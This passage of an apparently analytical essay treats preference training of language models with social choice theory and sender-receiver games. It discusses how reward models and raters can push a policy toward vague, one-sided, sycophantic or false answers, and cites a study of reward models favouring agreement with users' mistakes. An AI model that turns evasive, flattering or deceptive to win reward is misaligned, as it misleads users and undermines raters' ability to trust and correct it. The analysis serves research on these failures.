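Their system can also combine predicted agreement using a family of formulas in which a parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight dissatisfied members get. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the mean, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches max-min. In the four-answer table, the clear answer wins until $\alpha$ reaches about 2.8, and the vague answer wins beyond that (own arithmetic). But when Bakker and colleagues compared formulas, they found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement. This may be because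 all the drafts came from a model already tuned to write consensus statements, so there were few one-sided drafts to reject.

DeepMind's later Habermas Machine added rounds of criticism and a vote among complete statements. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead apply max-min while generating the text. They represent each participant by a language model prompted with her opinion, score a statement by the lowest probability any of these models assigns it, and search for the statement with the highest score. They warn that a search that considers only the next token (a word or part of a word) may pick "less informative tokens that avoid commitment". A search that looks several tokens ahead can find a statement that begins controversially but becomes acceptable once qualified.

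Their best search scored 2.9 on their measure of how improbable the text is for the least satisfied participant, where lower is better. The best of four ordinary samples scored 6.4, and the original Habermas Machine scored 15.7, possibly because a different model wrote its statements. The comparison covers only three scenarios and doesn't measure vagueness. In a separate check, the language models' probabilities correlated only weakly with people's own ratings of statements.

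Several recent systems guard against vagueness more directly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) includes a prompt for a single, clear stance with a very high level of detail, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes one for a bridging position that "engages substantively with the topic". The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026) separates quality from popular support because a statement like "the wage should be fair" may have plenty of support but little quality. In effect, these instructions add a reward for content. In the four-answer table, a bonus of slightly more than half a point for an informative answer would be enough for the clear answer to win under max-min (own arithmetic).

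### How far pooled training can fall short of the best average

Suppose the aim is to maximize average approval. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much of that approval a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $s$ measures how consistently she picks the answer she likes better. (They write $\beta$ for $s$, but here $\beta$ already stands for the strength of training.) The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations of raters, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

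They prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $s = 5$, this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose about 20% of raters give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining raters give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. At $s = 5$, every comparison then splits evenly, so the data can't show which answer is special. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, against 0.08 for the others (own arithmetic, based on the construction in their proof).

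More consistent raters make this problem worse. When raters waver between two answers, the size of the majority partly reflects how strongly they feel. But if a rater always picks her favourite, her choices don't show whether she prefers it slightly or strongly.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's answers, mixing several answers if necessary. It does this without fitting reward scores, and its worst-case distortion is exactly $D(s)$, the lowest possible. Without a penalty for leaving the base policy, RLHF reduces to Borda count. RLHF's distortion is then at most $D(s)^2$, or about 6.4 at $s = 5$, and for very consistent raters it is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

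With a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's worst-case distortion is much larger and can grow exponentially in $s$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the base policy almost never gives. The fitted scores capture how the other two answers fare against the popular one, but not how they compare with each other, which the scores describe poorly. Because the limit prevents the policy from moving to the popular answer, training can only favor one of the other two, and it favors the much worse one. The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the base policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, which is closer to what happens when the compared answers are sampled from the model itself.

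These worst cases are a poor guide to the speed camera example. Suppose the scores in the four-answer table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and raters choose with some noise, as in the distortion model. Borda count then picks the clear answer if raters choose an answer they score one point higher less than about 80% of the time, and the one-sided answer for camp A if they choose it more often than that. Nash learning switches at almost the same point, so its better guarantee makes little difference here. Picking the one-sided answer also loses little, since the clear answer's average utility is only about 8% higher (own arithmetic).

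*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends the guarantee to Nash learning with the usual penalty by comparing its policy with others that stay at least as close to the base policy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the effect of giving some sources of training data more weight. Under RLHF, giving a source more weight might raise or lower average welfare, depending on the source, because training only ensures that these effects cancel on average. If developers chose the weights to maximise welfare, the effect would be zero for every source.

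The average score can be good even when one camp is served badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it, and looks for a method to protect several overlapping groups at once. In the four-answer table, when raters are highly consistent, Nash learning always gives the one-sided answer for A, which camp B scores at 1.

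### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison forces a rater to choose even when she would accept both answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each answer was acceptable. For instance, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study used 107 prompts with three answers each, and three participants judged each answer.

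On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority (two of the three participants). The three positions in the set had majority support on nearly equal numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73), but picking only the most accepted answer would have made one position look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner shows which answer is most widely accepted but hides others that most people would also accept.

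The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers (own arithmetic). Raters often found several answers acceptable, but we can't conclude from this figure alone that they did so because they belong to groups with different outlooks. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which would have kept a score for every answer instead of discarding all but one.

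Asking raters whether an answer is acceptable would also change the outcome for the speed cameras, depending on the score they require. If they require at least 3, everyone accepts both the clear answer and the vague one, so the two tie. If they require 3.5, the vague answer is the only one everyone accepts. If they require 4, nobody accepts the vague answer, and the clear answer ties with the one-sided answer for A at 60% acceptance (own arithmetic).

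## A trained policy in place of a reasoning sender

A sender in a game picks the message with the highest payoff, even if it has never used that message before. Preference training starts from a model that already gives some answers more often than others, and makes its higher-scoring answers more frequent. The trained policy therefore doesn't necessarily give the answer that the reward model ranks highest. How often it is vague depends partly on how often it was vague before training, which equilibrium theory doesn't account for.

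### Reweighting the model's habits

The training objective described earlier, average reward less a penalty for leaving the base policy, has an exact solution. Shapira and colleagues build their analysis on it:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average weight under the base policy, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution.

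Suppose that on some prompt every vague answer has a reward 0.3 higher than every clear one, and that $\beta$ is 5. Each vague answer then gets $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times the weight of a clear one. If the base policy was vague 20% of the time, the trained policy is vague about 53% of the time. If the base policy was vague 1% of the time, the trained policy is vague only about 4% of the time (own arithmetic).

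Training multiplies the odds of a vague answer by the same factor in both cases, but odds that start very small remain small. Half the answers would be vague at a $\beta$ of about 4.6 in the first case and about 15 in the second (own arithmetic). As $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the base policy could give at all. That limit is the closest match to the sender in a game, who always picks the best message.

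The four answers about speed cameras from the previous section show how much the base policy can affect the result of training. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled comparisons ranked the one-sided answer for camp A highest. The table gives the results of training two base policies on the scores from that fit, with $\beta$ at 5 (own arithmetic).

| Answer | Reward | Even base policy | After training | Cautious base policy | After training |
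|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided for A | 0.31 | 25% | 66% | 2% | 7% |
| Clear, evidence-based | 0.10 | 25% | 23% | 60% | 77% |
| Vague | −0.10 | 25% | 8% | 30% | 14% |
| One-sided for B | −0.31 | 25% | 3% | 8% | 1% |

The reward is the same in both cases, yet one model mostly sides with camp A and the other mostly gives the clear answer.

A tendency to answer truthfully can survive training in the same way. Suppose the camera example had no reward for accuracy, so that "the cameras reduced accidents" scored 0.6 and the denial 0.4 whatever the truth was. A sender who picked the higher-scoring answer would always say that the cameras worked. If the base policy gives the true answer 80% of the time in either state and $\beta$ is 5, the trained policy says the cameras worked 92% of the time when they did and 40% of the time when they did not. Someone who knew these rates and initially gave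 the claim a 50% probability would raise it to 69% on hearing it (own arithmetic). The trained policy is less reliable than the base policy, but its answers still carry information, even though the reward did not encourage accuracy.

### Which traits training amplifies

The formula also shows which features of the answers become more common. Let $g(x,y)$ measure some trait of an answer, for instance 1 if it is vague and 0 if it is not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

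$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

By the reweighting formula, the average of $g$ after training is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$, subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's answers.

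For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, let $p$ be its share under the base policy. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the answers that have it and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. The change in its share is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 when $p$ is 20% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, which is why the rare habit grew so little in the first example. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify if the base model assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes, because it then almost never agrees with a user who is wrong.

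The theorem doesn't require raters to like the trait. Suppose they care only about courtesy, which adds 1 to an answer's reward, and 60% of the base policy's vague answers are courteous but only 30% of its clear ones. With $\beta$ at 2, the share of vague answers rises from 20% to 29%, although no rater prefers a vague answer to an equally courteous clear one (own arithmetic). A sender in a sender game pools because pooling raises its payoff, whereas a policy can become vaguer because vagueness happened to occur alongside something else that was rewarded.

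The average rewards of vague and clear answers reliably show which kind will become more common only when training is gentle, with a small $\beta$. At higher values, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-reward answers, so a few of them can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which fits vagueness well. Suppose that every vague answer has a reward of 1, since nobody loves it or hates it, while one in ten clear answers is excellent and has a reward of 2, and the rest have 0. The average reward is then 1 for vague answers and 0.2 for clear ones. If 20% of answers are vague at the start, that share rises to 29% when $\beta$ is 1. Once $\beta$ passes about 2.2, vague answers lose share instead, and at 5 they make up fewer than 2% of answers (own arithmetic).

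A similar problem arises one step earlier, in the raters' comparisons. Suppose vague answers win 60% of comparisons against nine out of every ten clear answers, and 1% against the tenth. They win about 54% of all comparisons, yet a Bradley-Terry fit gives them a lower average score than the clear answers, because it needs a large score gap to account for the lopsided defeats (own arithmetic). Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of winning, so winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward.

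Best-of-$N$ also depends on how often the base policy gives each kind of answer, but it uses only the order of the scores. If every vague answer outscores every clear one, picking the best of four gives a vague answer 59% of the time when the base policy gives one 20% of the time, and 4% of the time when the base policy gives one 1% of the time (own arithmetic). These results would be the same whether the vague answers scored higher by 0.01 or by 0.3.

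Shapira and colleagues also show that the smallest correction that would stop a trait from becoming more common is to subtract $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every answer that has it. In the first example the correction is 0.3, which would keep vague answers at their original 20% (own arithmetic). The correction requires a reliable detector of the trait. They warn that neutrality is hard to tell apart from soft endorsement, and a detector of vagueness would have to avoid penalising honest statements of uncertainty.

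### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used quiz questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then scored these answers with three public reward models fitted to human comparisons, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

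On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake had a higher average score than the answers that corrected it. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and it hardly varied between reward models.

Shapira and colleagues produced the two sets of answers by giving one model two different hidden instructions, which may have changed more than agreement. The agreeing answers may also have sounded more encouraging, which a reward model could favour for its own sake, and the experiment didn't control for length or tone. Because the two sets were equal in size, the scores show how the reward leans but not how often a model would agree without those instructions. We need both to predict the effect of training, because that effect depends on the factor $p(1-p)$.

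In a second test, they divided the prompts by the direction of the average gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a second model. As $N$ grew, the selected answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This was likely but not guaranteed. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but best-of-$N$ depends on the highest scores rather than the averages, and the gap was measured on another model's answers. The second model also endorsed mistakes more often after full RLHF than before it.

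Neither test measured vagueness. The same method would work for vagueness, using sets of vague and clear answers to neutral questions instead of sets of agreeing and correcting answers.

### Do learners reach the equilibria of cheap talk?

The reweighting formula takes the reward as given, but in a sender game the payoff from a message depends on how the receiver reacts, and that reaction depends on what the sender has been saying. Garrido-Merchán notes that reinforcement learning researchers, unlike economists, ask whether learning will lead the players in such games to a useful way of communicating. Two studies of this question in Crawford and Sobel's game reach different answers.

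Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let both players learn. The state takes one of six values from 0 to 1, the sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven actions. Each player keeps a table of estimated payoffs, one for every choice in every situation it can face, and updates an estimate each time it makes the corresponding choice. It usually picks the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments, and the experiments die out over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias, for up to ten million rounds per run.

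Nearly all the runs ended at or very close to an equilibrium. At the few levels of bias where play did not reach one, the players could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best reply. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, play reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 0.1, complete honesty is an equilibrium because a sender gains nothing by claiming the next state up. The learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero.

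The learners did not reason and had no language to start from, so this is fairly strong support for using equilibria to predict what reward learners do. But in one result that doesn't fit, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the sender. This happened when low states were more common than high ones, and Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for it.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen keep the learning sender but replace the learning receiver with a rational one. In every round, the receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds to a message by choosing the average state in which that policy would send it. Like one customer among many, the receiver doesn't try to teach the sender anything.

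When the sender's and receiver's interests agree, babbling can't last. If one message becomes slightly more common in some state, the receiver's action after it moves slightly towards that state. The sender then does slightly better by using the message there, so it becomes more common still. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 possible states, any outcome the process settles on gives at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. In 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, babbling and full honesty, the lowest result equaled that bound.

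With conflicting interests, the process never settles. They prove that no equilibrium of the game is stable once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, provided the sender experiments little enough. In their simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses one message for the highest states and keeps changing its messages for the rest. In all of these lower states together, it learns to send the message of the next state up. The lowest state's message falls out of use, and the receiver then hears it only when the sender is experimenting. Since the message could now come from any state, the receiver answers it with the middle action. The sender finds that action attractive in the middle states, so it starts using the message there, and the upward shift begins again.

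The meanings of the messages keep changing, but the receiver always knows the current ones, so the messages are very informative. Both players do better than in the game's best equilibrium. This result comes only from simulations, and the sender gains less when experimentation declines more slowly.

The two studies differ in how fast the receiver adapts and in whether experimentation ever stops. These differences could matter because they affect what happens to abandoned messages. In Condorelli and Furlan's tables, a message that nobody sends keeps the last reaction the receiver learned for it. When they gave the sender nine messages for six states, it left the spare ones unused, and the receiver's reactions to them gave it no reason to start using them. Calvano and colleagues' receiver reinterprets an abandoned message at once, which makes the message worth sending again. But the studies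 differ in both features at once, and also in the number of states, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

Neither learner could carry out Bayesian persuasion, because the receiver never reacts to a single departure from the policy. Their results apply only to cheap talk.

### A reward model that does not learn to doubt

Both studies have a single receiver, whereas preference training has a divided pool of raters. The senders in the studies have at most a couple of dozen messages, which initially have no meaning, while a language model starts with a whole language and habits in using it.

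The language a model learns in pretraining probably matters a good deal. Calvano and colleagues gave each message a literal meaning by adding a small cost for departing from it or by including some receivers who take messages at face value. The same patterns of communication appeared, but the sender now used the literal vocabulary. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked language models to play the game, the models also kept close to literal reports, mostly announcing the state plus their bias. Instructions to maximise the payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. But when the prompt gave the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could evidently work out the equilibrium, but did not play it without that hint. None of these models were trained on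 the game's payoffs, so the experiment shows the habits that such training would start from.

The largest difference is in the receiver, the reward model, which developers usually keep frozen while they train the policy on its scores. If the policy starts calling false claims true, saying that a claim is true still gets the score it earned when the base policy said it more honestly.

Freezing the receiver doesn't change when honesty is the sender's best choice. Farrell and Gibbons's conditions depend on whether the sender would gain from a lie that the receivers believe, and a frozen reward model scores a lie as if the receivers believed it. In the camera example, honesty still needs an accuracy bonus of at least 0.2. If the bonus is smaller, the receivers in an equilibrium recognize the sender's incentive to lie and stop believing the sender, so lying gains nothing. A frozen reward model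 continues to reward lies, so training keeps moving the policy towards lying.

Vague answers escape suspicion in the same way. In the earlier case, with easily satisfied camps and a bonus between 0.8 and 1.2, vagueness failed because listeners could take it as an admission that the cameras had failed. A frozen reward model can't make that inference, so the vague answer keeps its score.

When a question has many possible answers, a receiver who trusts the sender can do better than one in equilibrium. In Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias of 0.1, if the receiver acts on whatever number the sender reports, the sender adds 0.1 to the truth and reports 1 for every state above 0.9. The receiver's average loss is then about 0.009, compared with about 0.031 in the most informative equilibrium (own arithmetic). Exaggerating a number by a known amount preserves most of the information in it, whereas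 lying about a yes-or-no claim removes it all.

### What fresh ratings would restore

After one round of training, developers can sample answers from the new policy, have people rate them, refit the reward model and train again. *RLHF Deciphered* explains that this helps because the first reward model was trained mostly on low-scoring answers from an early policy, so its scores become unreliable for high-scoring ones. Repeating the process is effective, but expensive and slow.

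Collecting new ratings could also bring back the receiver's side of the game, because raters may trust the policy less by then. Suppose the two camps are hard to please, as in an earlier example. Camp A is satisfied only if it ends up giving the claim a probability above 3/4, and camp B only if it ends up below 1/4. Raters know how often the current policy tells the truth. Each round of training restarts from a base policy that is truthful 80% of the time, with $\beta$ at 5 and no accuracy bonus.

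| Policy that raters judge | Belief after "the cameras worked" | Belief after "they did not" | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80% | 20% | "They worked", by 0.2 |
| After round 1 | 69% | 12% | "They did not", by 0.4 |
| After round 2 | 91% | 40% | "They worked", by 0.6 |
| After round 3 | 54% | 7% | "They did not", by 0.4 |

(The table is own arithmetic; the beliefs are the probabilities that the cameras worked.)

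Training first makes the policy claim success too often. Camp A stops trusting the claim, so the denial scores higher, and training then makes the policy overuse the denial. The policy then alternates between those of rounds 2 and 3 for as long as the rounds continue. As in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, a receiver who keeps adapting to the sender prevents the process from settling, although here the language only alternates between two slants and nobody gains from a richer vocabulary.

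The swings come from the sharp thresholds. If each camp's approval instead rises smoothly with its belief, "the cameras worked" leads by 0.12 under the base policy and by almost 0.12 after the first round, so fresh ratings change very little (own arithmetic). The claim becomes less convincing as the policy overuses it, but the denial becomes more convincing by nearly as much.

Raters also lag behind the policy, even when developers repeat the procedure, because rounds of human ratings are rare compared with the policy's updates. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slow receiver would make communication less informative, since the sender would be adapting to outdated reactions. The cycles they describe might then grow more extreme or collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's result suggests a milder possibility, because play settled even though their receiver learned no faster than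 the sender.

Some studies of repeated rounds have no receiver who could change her mind. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a larger reward model in place of human raters to label the answers in every round. This is a sensible way to study errors in the smaller reward model, which is refitted during the experiment. But the larger model scores a sentence by the same standard however the policy has come to use it, so the experiment can't show raters losing trust.

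The nearest example of a language model learning as a sender has a similar limit. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has one language model send messages to another and trains the sender on the resulting payoff. The receiver's parameters stay fixed, so it can react differently to different messages but can't learn during training that the sender has become less reliable. This resembles training against a frozen reward model, except that the reward depends on the receiver's action, as in a true sender game.

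*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a game in which one learning sender addresses any number of receivers. The sender's reward depends on all the receivers' actions together, so it must account for each message's effect on all of them, as a policy must with two camps of raters. Condorelli and Furlan leave open the related question of whether a common language would still emerge among learners whose interests differ, and who would lose by it. An experiment on preference training would need to combine a language model as the sender, raters from opposed camps as the receivers, and new ratings collected often enough for the raters' trust to respond to the policy's behavior.

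## Raters who do not reason back from the answer to the policy

In equilibrium, a receiver knows what the sender would say in each state and discounts the message accordingly. Raters see a few answers, don't know the policy and score quickly. Collecting fresh ratings may therefore not correct a frozen reward model's failure to discount answers, because the raters didn't discount them either.

### How a vague answer escapes suspicion

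If both camps are easily satisfied, as in the earlier example, and the accuracy bonus is between 0.8 and 1.2, the sender would like to report success and stay vague about failure. But a receiver who knows this policy infers failure from a vague answer.

To reach the same conclusion, a rater has to notice that the answer contains no verdict and know how often the policy leaves one out when claims are true and when they are false. She can't learn this by counting vague answers. If half of all claims are false, a policy that is vague at random half the time gives about as many vague answers as one that is vague exactly when the claim is false. She can tell the two policies apart only on claims whose truth she knows, but a few are enough. Five such claims that all fit the selective policy would raise its probability from 50% to 97% (own arithmetic).

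If raters don't treat evasion as an admission, the sender prefers vagueness to an unwelcome truth until the bonus reaches 1.2, but if they did, a bonus of 0.2 would be enough for full honesty (own arithmetic). The raters' mistake matters only when the policy is vague in only one state, because when it is vague in both, a rational rater's belief also stays at one half.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) models and tests a similar situation. The sender knows a number, wants the receiver to guess high, and may disclose any range that contains the number. The sender can't lie, so this is disclosure of hard evidence rather than cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender discloses the range from the true number up to the maximum, just as a college ranked tenth calls itself a top-10 college. Sophisticated receivers guess the bottom of the range, while naive ones guess the middle.

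In the laboratory version, the numbers ran from 0 to 5. A sender with a 2 should disclose "2 to 5", which leads a naive receiver to guess 3.5. The most common messages were close to this pattern, and the receivers were indeed a mix of naive and sophisticated.

Deversi and colleagues also studied a rule that made senders either give the exact number or say nothing. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and half of the receivers are naive. Under the rule, senders stay silent about numbers below one third, and the receivers' average squared error falls from 0.042 to 0.022 (calculated here from their model). In the experiment, the raw data showed no overall improvement. An improvement appeared when Deversi and colleagues left out senders who departed from the theory, or just the 12 of 1,185 observations in which a sender with the highest number said nothing. A comparable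 rule for a language model would let it give a definite verdict or openly refuse, but not answer vaguely.

### Different priors and sound reasoning

A rater who resists an answer may still be reasoning well. Suppose camp A initially gives the claim about the cameras a probability of 70%, camp B gives it 30%, and everyone accepts the claim if they think it more likely true than false. After a vague answer, camp A accepts the claim and camp B rejects it. Both camps are then easily satisfied in the earlier sense, so vagueness can earn approval from both, even though all their members follow Bayes' rule and fear both kinds of mistake equally (own arithmetic).

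Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people have different priors about a claim that is either true or false, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. The theorem assumes that they agree on how reliable the evidence is.

Suppose a study of the cameras has an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. Camp A thinks the study will probably favour the cameras, and expects it to raise camp B's belief from 30% to about 43% on average. Camp B expects the same study to lower camp A's belief from 70% to about 57% on average. If the study were certain to be right, camp A would expect camp B's belief to average 70% afterwards, and camp B would expect camp A's to average 30%. Neither camp expects its own belief to change on average (own arithmetic).

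Partisans who want to win over the other side should therefore all prefer a policy of clear, informative answers, if they judge the policy before seeing the answers. But a rater in preference training judges an answer after reading it, and by then one camp knows that the answer is bad news for its side.

The theorem also implies that both camps expect evidence to reduce their disagreement, though a particular finding can widen it. Kartik and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that no finding can move two such people in opposite directions. If "the cameras reduced accidents" made camp A more confident of the claim and camp B less confident, the camps would have to disagree about how much to trust the model, or at least one of them would not be following Bayes' rule.

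### Raters who believe what they read

Credulous receivers do depart from it. They take a message literally, whatever the sender's motives. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add them to Crawford and Sobel's game. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the receivers is credulous, the rest know how the sender speaks, and the sender wants the average response to exceed the true state $\theta$ by $b$. In equilibrium the sender reports

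$$m(\theta) = \theta + \frac{b}{\lambda}.$$

Credulous receivers respond to the reported number, so their responses are too high by $b/\lambda$. The others subtract the exaggeration and respond to $\theta$ exactly. The average response is then too high by $b$, which is what the sender wanted. With a bias of 0.1, the sender overstates by 0.2 if half of the receivers are credulous and by 1 if only a tenth are (own arithmetic), because the fewer credulous receivers there are, the further each must be misled to move the average by the same amount.

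Credulity therefore makes the sender's language inflated and precise, while fully strategic receivers would get at most two coarse messages at the same bias. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise find that language is inflated and information more precise when the receiver may be naive. The exact formula requires a scale with no upper limit. On a scale with a maximum, the sender runs out of room to exaggerate, and Kartik and colleagues note that messages then reveal the state only up to some threshold. The effect of speed cameras has a maximum, since they can't prevent more accidents than would have happened without them.

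The formula also extends to two camps. In the earlier average-listener model, the sender wanted the average action to be 0.1 higher when receivers with biases of −1/2 and +1/2 were split 60 to 40. If half of each camp is credulous and the scale is unbounded, the sender overstates the state by 0.2. If the camps are equal in size, it has no reason to exaggerate (own arithmetic). On a question of degree, then, credulous raters should lead the sender to overstate more as the imbalance between the camps grows, but not to be particularly vague.

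### Raters who underestimate what an answer gives away

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe another mistake. Their players know how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter $\chi$ measures the error, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a player who infers nothing from what others do.

In one of their examples, a seller knows whether a used car is worthless or good. A good car is worth \$3,000 to the buyer and \$2,000 to the seller, the price is \$1,000, and the two kinds are equally common. Only the owner of a worthless car will sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks the car on offer has a $\chi/2$ chance of being good, so she values it at \$1,500$\chi$ and buys if $\chi$ is above two thirds.

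The same formula applies to a policy that reports success and is vague about failure. After a vague answer, a rater who starts at one half gives the claim a probability of $\chi/2$, where a rational rater would give it zero. If $\chi$ is above one half, her belief stays above the 1/4 that an easily satisfied member of camp A needs. But cursed reasoning weakens clear answers just as much, so her belief would also be $\chi/2$ if the policy openly admitted failure. Camp A would be just as satisfied, and the sender would gain nothing from vagueness (own arithmetic). Vagueness has an advantage only if raters believe a clear verdict and don't ask why a vague answer lacks one. The naive receivers in *Spin Doctors* behave this way, but cursed reasoning alone doesn't produce this behavior in cheap talk.

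A $\chi$ above one half is plausible for some people. Eyster and Rabin estimate values of about 0.4 to 0.9 from auctions with four or more bidders, and report that nearly any value between 0 and 0.6 fits the experiments they examined better than full rationality. They also apply the model to politicians who can reveal or conceal their past. Rational voters would assume the worst of a politician who kept quiet, but cursed voters may not. A 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey supports this. But Deversi and colleagues point out that this experiment and two later ones reached full disclosure after enough repetitions. People can apparently learn to distrust silence when they play often and see the results.

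Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, propose that people neglect the information in hypothetical events but infer correctly from events they have observed. A rater has seen the answer, unlike a bidder, who has to imagine winning the auction, so on this account she would interpret a vague answer correctly if she knew the policy. But the naive receivers in *Spin Doctors* had also seen the message, and they still guessed the middle of the range.

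### Raters who update by a different rule

Raters could also know the policy perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) study a sender who faces such a receiver and can commit to a policy, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can. They cover updating rules that distort the correct belief in a fixed way. A conservative receiver, for instance, ends up between her prior and the belief Bayes' rule would give her.

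The prosecutor's example shows that such errors can hurt or help the sender. A rational judge convicts 60% of defendants. If the judge moves only halfway from the prior of 30% to the correct probability, she convicts only when the evidence makes guilt at least 70% likely, and the conviction rate falls to 43%. If she instead neglects base rates and uses only the square root of the prior odds, the prosecutor can incriminate about two thirds of innocent defendants and get convictions in 76% of cases (own arithmetic).

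de Clippel and Zhang identify the extremes. The best receiver for a sender is a gullible one who adopts any belief suggested to her, and the worst is a stubborn one who never updates. Between these, they prove that a sender can't rank any two different rules with invertible distortions, Bayes' rule included, without knowing what everyone wants. An error may even protect the receiver. In their example of a firm that advertises to a customer, a moderate bias against the product makes the customer better off, because the firm must reserve its recommendation for cases in which the product suits her well.

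Their framework also explains why people confuse different priors with faulty updating. Relative to the sender's prior, a Bayesian receiver with a different prior seems to distort the evidence, and the same mathematics covers both cases. They differ when the evidence is conclusive. A rater who starts at 30% and follows Bayes' rule goes to 100% when she sees proof, while a conservative rater who moves only halfway stops at 65% (my arithmetic). Better evidence in the answers would eventually bring groups of Bayesian raters into agreement, but conservative groups might still disagree.

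### What the ratings contain

Research on actual raters fits quick, literal reading better than careful inference, though it doesn't single out any of these models. In its 2023 study of sycophancy, Anthropic found in existing human preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Raters may prefer agreement because they like agreeable wording, or because of the judgements of competence described earlier. The preference for convincing falsehoods suggests that good writing can hide errors from raters or make up for them.

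Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research in which people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. They distinguish people with no opinion, who answer to be cooperative, from people who form a preference on the spot and might form another if the wording changed. Raters can also interpret the task differently, for instance if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, and repeating the question won't expose this if each rater answers consistently.

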